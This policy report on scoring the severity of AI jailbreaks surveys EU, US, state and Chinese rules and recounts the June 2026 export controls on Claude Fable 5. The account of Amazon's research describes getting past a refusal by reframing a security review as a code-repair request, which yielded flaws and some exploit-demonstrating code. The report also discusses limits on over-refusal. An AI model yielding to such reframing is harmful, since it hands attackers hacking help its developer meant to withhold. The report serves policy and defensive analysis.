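When a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the Forum still expects the developer to handle it through ordinary security practice and the platform's usual policies. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak gives them no new capability unless the model does it better than the services on sale.

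### 0DIN's score

The company 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, uses a different kind of score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula that runs from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *R* + 0.30 × *F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and *M* is the share of tested models. *R* is the share of harmful subjects to which an attacker can redirect the technique, and *F* is how faithfully the output fulfils the request. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

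The formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would get the same score in 2021 and today, other things being equal. It also favours techniques that work on many companies' models. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on the most capable model in the test, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.30 + 0.30), or 6.65, slightly below 0DIN's example. Under the industry drafts, it could well be the more serious of the two, because the most capable model is the one most likely to offer something existing tools can't.

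The formula makes more sense for 0DIN's purpose. In *jef framework expansion giving back to the ai safety community*, the company says it uses the score to sort hundreds of reports a month. For that it needs a quick, repeatable way to see how widely a technique works, and counting vendors and models is much easier than estimating what a criminal could have done without the models. The score would be less useful to an official who wants to know whether a model has become dangerous.

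### A baseline that depends on other developers

Because both industry drafts compare a jailbreak with existing tools, one weakly guarded model can lower the scores of jailbreaks on every other model. This could matter a lot, because FAR.AI found many more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Claude Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. If someone later jailbreaks Fable 5 and gets help that a jailbroken Grok 4.5 could also give, an assessor may conclude that the attacker has gained nothing.

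The comparison can even become circular. Suppose two equally capable models each have an easy jailbreak. An assessor gives the first jailbreak zero for capability gain because the attacker could have used the other model, then gives the second zero for the same reason. Both developers get a reassuring grade, although their models give attackers an ability that no well-guarded tool provides.

Whether this happens depends on what assessors count as available. A weaker model that anyone can use without a jailbreak clearly belongs in the baseline. A rival's model that needs its own jailbreak is a less clear case, but excluding it would seem artificial when FAR.AI could find such a jailbreak for about $58. Open-weight models also belong in the baseline, and they lower it permanently because nobody can recall the copies.

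People who defend a moving baseline usually argue that the score should help a developer decide what to fix first. Patching a jailbreak does little to protect anyone if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it also takes that help away from defenders. Anthropic made this kind of comparison for the technique Amazon reported in June. The argument is sound but limited. A weak rival also lowers the score only for tasks it can do, so a jailbreak that releases abilities unique to the strongest model keeps its high score.

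But a regulator may want to know how dangerous the whole market is, and a score for added danger doesn't measure that. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If every developer waits for the others to improve first, each can point to low scores while nothing gets safer. One solution is to grade each jailbreak twice, once against all available tools and once against only those that work without a jailbreak. When developers are all waiting on each other, the second grade would show the danger that the first one misses.

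Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak can also become less serious even if the model's developer does nothing. A flaw-finding ability that only one model has in June may be common by December, so a jailbreak that unlocks it would add less risk by then. That doesn't undo any attacks that took place in between.

### Who does the grading

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this with software companies that maintain their own scales for rating flaws, and favours having an organisation with broader membership maintain the standard. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is already developing a wider scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives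 among the founding members, so moving the standard there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

Anthropic's rule that discretion can only raise a score offers some protection, because a company can't calculate a high score and then lower it. But the rule doesn't prevent a low estimate at the start. Capability gain is the most important estimate and the most subjective, and a zero there ends the process. To challenge that estimate, an outside assessor would need to see the model's output and the tools used for comparison.

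Independent graders can also have interests, since a researcher who finds a jailbreak may gain money or attention from a high score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports a possible case from ordinary software. In November 2026, Oracle, which helps maintain the affected Java software, rated a new flaw 8.1, or high. Calif, the security firm that found it, rated it 9.2, or critical. They used different versions of CVSS, so the gap doesn't prove that either was biased, but it shows that even a mature scale with public rules can put the same flaw in two categories.

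### What adding points can hide

Adding up the points lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. Two imaginary jailbreaks can show this, with each component scored from zero to three as in the Forum's draft.

| Component | Hard-to-find attack on power stations | Popular prompt for mediocre malware |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 1 |
| Scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 3 |
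| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

The malware prompt is much more serious by simple addition. That may be right, since criminals will use it far more often. But a government might care more about the power stations, because a single successful attack could be a disaster.

This objection has a mathematical reply. Expected harm is the harm from one attack multiplied by the expected number of attacks. If each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", and if we read it that way, a simple sum is a reasonable estimate of expected harm.

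The reply fails at the top of the scale, where there are no more points to give. If each point stands for a tenfold increase in harm, the two-point difference in capability gain between the jailbreaks in the table represents a hundredfold difference. But if a long national power cut would do a hundred million times as much damage as the malware, the difference should be eight points. The power-station jailbreak would then score nine for capability gain and, if nothing else changed, tie with the malware prompt at 10.

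Both drafts have some protection against this. Anthropic's assessors can raise the final level, but only if they notice that the sum has given the wrong one. The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, which should stop the other components from outweighing it completely. Publishing the separate scores along with the total would let an official see a three for capability gain even when the total is low.

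The two industry drafts may also miss the most catastrophic misuse, because neither covers biological or chemical weapons. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum's framework is for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic's scale has the same limit. Both may have started with hacking partly because the US order concerned a cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see a similar imbalance in how researchers can report jailbreaks, with an open channel for hacking but a closed one for chemical and biological weapons. They attribute this to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks.

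Capability gain would be a useful measure in biology too, but an assessor couldn't just copy the cyber scale. Developers can often fix a software flaw once they know about it, but there is no comparable fix for a published method of making a pathogen more dangerous. Breadth would probably matter more, because making a biological weapon takes many different steps. It would also be harder to test whether the output works, since the test itself could be dangerous.

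### Lessons from rating software flaws

Software companies have used CVSS as a common way to describe severity for nearly two decades, and both industry drafts borrow from it. Its history shows how such scores can be misused. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS measures severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. Organisations nevertheless used it to set repair deadlines. The article cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

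Two flaws can both have high severity scores but differ in how dangerous they are. Both of the new Java flaw's scores were high, but an attack works only on certain processors and has to suit the version of Java and the application. By 18 November, the day after Calif published the details, nobody had reported an attack. Log4Shell also had a very high score, and attackers have exploited it for years.

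Security specialists responded by adding other tools. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that an organisation using it can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work that CVSS would require. Another method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, uses a series of decisions about exploitation and context instead of a single number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with that method.

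The jailbreak drafts avoid part of the problem because they include ease of use and discovery, which affect how likely an attack is. They still leave out the setting where a model is used. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a serious threat in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A developer can't know every customer's setting, so customers would have to adjust the scores themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never adjusted their CVSS scores either.

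A prediction system for jailbreaks would also need data on which techniques attackers are using. Many security firms can observe attacks on ordinary software, and the existing system combines data from several of them. Attempts to jailbreak a hosted model are visible mainly to its developer, so nobody could build an equivalent unless developers shared what they find in their logs.

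## What compliance means: the rules that bear on jailbreaks

A developer complies with a rule when it does what the rule requires and can show this with evidence the regulator accepts. For jailbreaks, that could mean stopping every attack, carrying out certain tests or reaching a set score. The main EU and US laws on frontier models mostly require testing and reporting, while China's standard for public AI services also sets required scores. None forbids jailbreaks outright, but some contain vaguer wording that a serious jailbreak could breach.

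### Outcome, process and benchmark rules

An outcome rule requires a result, such as no successful jailbreaks. A process rule requires conduct, such as testing, reporting and repair. A benchmark rule requires a set score on a specified test, such as refusing 95% of a list of harmful questions.

Food safety has rules of all three kinds. A law that makes a restaurant liable whenever a diner gets food poisoning is an outcome rule. A duty to record fridge temperatures is a process rule, and a limit on the bacteria in a food sample is a benchmark rule. A restaurant can keep perfect records and still poison someone, and a dirty kitchen can pass the sample test by luck.

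Each kind of rule also calls for different evidence. Under an outcome rule, one working jailbreak proves a breach, but a developer can't prove compliance however many attacks fail, because a later one may work. Under a process rule, the developer shows its test results, decisions and incident reports. A regulator can check these fairly easily, but they may be in good order even when the safeguard is weak. Under a benchmark rule, anyone with the test can check the score, but it covers only the questions and attacks in the test.

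Many laws mix these approaches by requiring "appropriate" or "sufficient" safeguards. These words concern results, but someone still has to decide how good the results must be. Most of the legal uncertainty about jailbreaks comes from this wording.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

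In adversarial testing, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, including by jailbreaking it. Article 55 therefore obliges a developer to look for jailbreaks and reduce any serious risk they reveal, but it doesn't require that the testing find no jailbreaks.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 under the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and the fines for breaking them took effect a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. Claude Fable 5 came out in 2026, so it gets no extra time.

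Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the powers the European Commission gained in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission says its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, so a developer whose model had just been jailbroken would probably face questions well before a fine.

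Under *Article 55*, a developer can show compliance in three ways. A developer that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. It can also rely on an approved code of practice. A developer that does neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

### The Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what Article 55 means in practice. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Following the Code is an accepted way to demonstrate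 compliance, but the Code states that doing so isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

Measure 5.1 contains the wording that matters most for jailbreaks. Signatories must use appropriate safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or hostile retraining. They must also consider how they release the model, which for an open-weight model presumably includes the risk that attackers will retrain it. The Code sets no attack success rate, cost to jailbreak or number of expert hours that would count as sufficient.

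The rest of the Code suggests that safeguards are sufficiently robust if they keep the remaining risk acceptable. For each major risk, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and describes the safeguards each tier needs. It then tests the model and estimates the remaining risk. It may release the model, or keep it on the market, only if it finds that risk acceptable under criteria it has justified in writing.

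How much a jailbreak matters could therefore depend heavily on what the model can do. Weak safeguards may be enough for a model that knows little about pathogens, because it adds hardly any biological risk even when jailbroken, but a model that could guide someone through making a weapon needs much stronger ones. The developer also has to leave a margin for error in its judgement, partly to allow for attackers who get past the safeguards. This suggests that the Code was written in the expectation that some attacks would succeed.

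Developers write the criteria by which they judge themselves. The Code limits their discretion by giving the AI Office full access to each developer's safety framework and to a report on each model, including the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The Office can dispute those reasons, and it can now test the model itself. How strict the "sufficiently robust" standard is in practice will depend heavily on whether the Office uses these powers.

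The Code is more precise about protecting a model from theft than from jailbreaks. For theft, developers have to plan for several kinds of attacker, one of which Samwald and colleagues define as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For jailbreaks, the Code only requires testers to match the skill of whoever would plausibly misuse the model. If models had to withstand jailbreak attempts by such a team of professionals, probably no current frontier model would pass, since the UK AI Security Institute's specialists have often needed only hours to jailbreak one.

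### Evidence under the Code

Developers have to test their safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques, and the more the case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be. They must consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken. A static test like the MLCommons benchmark would help, but would hardly be enough by itself for a frontier model whose safety depends on resisting determined attackers.

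Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. The developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. A skilled team would probably jailbreak most models at least once in that time, so it would be odd to read the Code as treating every jailbreak as a failure.

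The developer puts the results in its report to the AI Office, along with the known limits of its safeguards and the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For example, it might state that the case depends on nobody finding a low-effort universal jailbreak for biology. If somebody found one, the developer would have to update the report within a reasonable time. If it could no longer call the risk acceptable, it would have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model before going on.

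Some of the Code's duties protect people who look for jailbreaks. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not using their access in ways that endanger the public. A developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

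The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A developer must report within two days of learning that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Its final report must explain the causes, including how anyone got past the safeguards. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm is at most a "near miss". It triggers none of these deadlines, but the developer may have to revise its report on the model.

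### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act sounds more like an outcome rule. High-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", according to the text reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX. The next sentence softens this by requiring technical measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, those measures must prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The requirement to detect and respond to attacks implies that providers don't have to prevent all of them.

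The article covers AI systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone can jailbreak it, but a company that builds a CV-screening tool on the same model may have to comply.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV to get a better score is clearly a third party. A recruiter who jailbreaks the tool is an authorised user, so this sentence probably doesn't cover the attack. A court could decide that the recruiter's authorisation doesn't extend to misuse, though that would stretch the wording.

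Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists the evidence that a provider should have, including documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. These are mostly records of work done, so a rule that is worded to require a result may in practice require only that providers follow a process.

Article 15 doesn't yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Member states, not the Commission, will impose most of the fines.

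### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which must publish how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. Jailbreaks matter under this law mainly as one way a catastrophe could happen.

Before releasing a new frontier model or substantially changing an existing one, a developer must publish a transparency report. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any evaluations by outsiders. The evidence of compliance is therefore largely public, but it doesn't necessarily show whether a developer's safeguards are effective.

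Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that led to a major attack would likely count, but one that a researcher demonstrated safely is much less likely to, since the law is about catastrophic risk and nothing catastrophic has happened.

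Members of the public can also report incidents, the law protects whistleblowers, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance (California Governor's Office, 2025). The statute caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That is small for the largest developers, especially compared with the EU's 3% of turnover, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 813, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes as a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI systems (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees California's legislation as a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements (MLex, 2026). On that account, the law helps establish who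 can audit a model and how, but doesn't require developers to pass an audit of their models' resistance to jailbreaks. California laws without an urgency clause normally take effect the following January, which for SB 813 would be 1 January 2027.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but she signed it in December 2025 after reaching an agreement with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they brought the Act closer to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. Those rules could in principle cover jailbreaks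 in much more detail than the Act does.

The Act covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main duty of large developers, as Davis Polk summarises it, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework for managing their models' risks. They must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. As in California, a developer that breaks the rules faces civil penalties.

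The duty to adhere to a published framework can turn a developer's promise into a legal obligation. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to 100 hours of outside testing before each release. If it does the testing and someone jailbreaks the model anyway, the developer has still kept its promise. If it instead promises that users will be unable to get help with cyberattacks, it has set an outcome rule for itself, and one serious jailbreak might show that it broke the promise and therefore the law. So developers with careful lawyers will presumably promise tests and repairs rather than results.

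### The executive order of June 2026

The US has no general federal law on the safety of frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which deals with the cybersecurity risks of these models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order sets up a voluntary partnership between the government, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators to find and fix software flaws. It encourages developers to let the government and "trusted partners" use models before release. It states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

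The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government would get access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The order gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to act, until 1 August. Because the review is voluntary, a developer breaks no rule by declining to take part. A developer that does take part also breaks no rule if its model is later jailbroken.

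Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is formally voluntary but sets up significant infrastructure, including classified benchmarks that the NSA administers. The firm describes the review as an evaluation of what models can do, which is different from testing how well their safeguards resist attack. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers can't train a model to pass them, but nobody outside the government can check whether they are good tests.

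### Proposals in Congress

Two proposals would replace this voluntary arrangement with binding duties. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill that MLex says would impose transparency and third-party auditing requirements on frontier developers. It would be a process rule, and a fairly demanding one if auditors had to test safeguards as well as read documents.

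Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

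Under the court requirement, officials who wanted to block a model because of a jailbreak would have to show what the jailbreak lets an attacker do and why the danger is imminent. Proving that someone had bypassed a safeguard would not be enough. This would protect developers from hasty orders, but officials might struggle to act in time if the evidence were classified or still uncertain.

### China's set refusal rates

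China has gone furthest in setting numerical standards for refusals. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, particularly services that could shape public opinion. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it is partly meant to support the registration of AI services, so a company that ignored it could have trouble getting approval.

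The main text requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be free of 31 listed types of risk. It also requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. An appendix gives reference methods for testing this.

| What the assessor tests | Smallest sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe |
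| Safety of answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Of the rules discussed here, only this standard sets a numerical limit on over-refusal. A model may refuse at most 15 of the 300 legitimate questions, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. The legitimate questions must cover delicate subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that avoids those subjects altogether should fail.

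The result depends partly on luck. A model that would refuse 93% of all the questions it should refuse has about a one-in-ten chance of passing on a random sample of 300. Larger samples would reduce this problem, and the standard allows them because it sets only a minimum sample size.

The bigger limitation is that the standard requires models to refuse *obviously* harmful questions, while many jailbreaks make a harmful question look like something else. The test questions must be able to draw out risky answers, and assessors must update them at least monthly, but the test method doesn't call for role-play, ciphers or attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Most of the 31 types of risk concern politics, discrimination, commercial wrongs and personal rights. None mentions hacking or biological weapons by name, though broad ones such as endangering national security could cover them.

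The standard deals with attacks mainly through process rules. Providers have to monitor inputs for malicious attacks, fix the problems they find and reassess the model after important updates. They also have to set and announce rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable its stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

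### If someone jailbreaks a model tomorrow

Suppose a researcher shows a frontier developer a universal jailbreak for hacking tomorrow, and nobody has yet used it to cause harm.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Does the jailbreak itself break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, through the Code | Yes | No, but it may be evidence that the safeguards were not "sufficiently robust" |
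| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Probably not, and only high-risk systems are covered |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, if the developer published what it had to and followed it |
| California, SB 813 | Probably from January 2027 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No, unless it shows that the developer departed from its framework |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Yes, but voluntary | No |
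| China's standard | Yes, as a recommendation | No, if the test scores stay within the limits |

The EU entry is the hardest to settle. A regulator would probably look at how much effort the jailbreak took, what it got the model to produce and whether the developer had anticipated it. The UK institute's specialists, for instance, took six hours to break GPT-5.5. OpenAI could reasonably argue that such safeguards were sufficient if it had expected some skilled attackers to get through.

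Grok 4.5 would be harder to defend because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of it so cheaply. xAI could still argue that the model adds little risk even when jailbroken. But if xAI had relied on the safeguards to make the risk acceptable, FAR.AI's result would be good evidence of a breach.

The developer's response to a jailbreak can also put it in breach. Under the Code, the developer must consider whether the jailbreak undermines its case for keeping the model on the market. If so, it must revise its report to the AI Office and bring the risk back to an acceptable level. A developer that kept selling the model unchanged, or told the Office that the safeguards still worked, would be in a much worse position than one that reported and fixed the problem.

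The duties change again if a criminal uses the jailbreak to shut down part of a power grid. If the disruption was serious and irreversible, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report it to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved. California would probably also require a report, within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. Reporting is a separate duty from having adequate safeguards, so a developer could breach either one while meeting the other.

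A developer could therefore suffer a serious jailbreak and still comply with every rule in the table. This gave Anthropic little protection in June 2026, because the government acted against Fable 5 under its separate export-control powers.

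## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government normally uses export controls on products sent abroad, such as advanced chips. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, the Commerce Department applied them to Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days. The controls lasted 18 days. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from unnamed officials or people close to Anthropic, and their accounts conflict on some important points.

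### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a source close to the company, that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. If officials did approve the release, they changed their minds within three days.

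On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models for customers. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios.

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but offered no details. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. If the 1 p.m. call was the first, as another source close to Anthropic suggested, the company received the order less than four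 and a half hours after hearing of the problem.

### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any foreign national, including those living in the US. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, but did not directly tell the company to switch the models off.

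The part about people in the US comes from the deemed-export rule. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in the US, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers a French engineer on a work visa, for example, but not citizens or permanent residents. A manufacturer can follow it fairly easily, because it knows which employees have seen its blueprints.

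The order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but an address doesn't reveal the nationality of someone in Chicago. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal a few hours earlier, so the result probably didn't surprise them much.

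The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Mythos 5 came back first, because its users were a small number of known organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use it. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic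 restored public access the next day.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce cited two legal powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets it place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, under the department's own regulations, lets it inform a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce does this through "is informed" letters, which take effect without public consultation, and it had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

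The weakest step in the legal argument is treating the use of a model as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes between government controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on access to it. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect some employees but no ordinary customers. Some outputs might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter covered all foreign access to both models, regardless of what the user requested.

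Commerce had previously held that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies still rely on. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

Commerce's best reply would probably be about distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If access lets a competitor copy the technology bit by bit, access starts to look like an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the compiled version,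 yet the regulations don't treat giving the compiled version to a foreign national in the US as an export.

The remedy also did not match the risk. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. In its letter, Commerce did not specify which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible on its face, though he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument in this case.

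### What Amazon's researchers did

The most detailed first-hand account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code containing flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. When the researchers asked it to repair the code instead, it complied, and they manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

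The researchers got past Fable 5's safety margin by changing how they asked, so this was a jailbreak, though Anthropic calls it a borderline case. Moussouris goes a little too far in arguing that it was ordinary defensive work and so not a bypass at all. But Moussouris is right that a model can't repair a flaw without first finding it. In practice, a developer who tries to stop a model from finding flaws will inevitably block some repairs too.

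Anthropic's description of the report became less reassuring. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, mentioned only a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June the company added that the model had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may just be one of the test scripts that Moussouris described, because the natural way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent. Still, someone who read only the first statement would have thought that the technique only found flaws.

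Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, he agreed that Amazon had obtained individual flaws and some code demonstrating them. He thought Mythos was unusual because it could search an enormous codebase for hours and combine the flaws it found into a complete attack. Amazon, he said, had not claimed to get that from Fable 5. He also defended Amazon's decision to do the research, arguing that a company that hosts a model shares responsibility for its security.

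Officials gave a much more alarming account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If true, the workaround would be close to a universal jailbreak. But the article gives no evidence for the claim, and the claim contradicts Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report. The officials may have been describing a second technique, or they may have misunderstood the first.

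### How severe the jailbreak was

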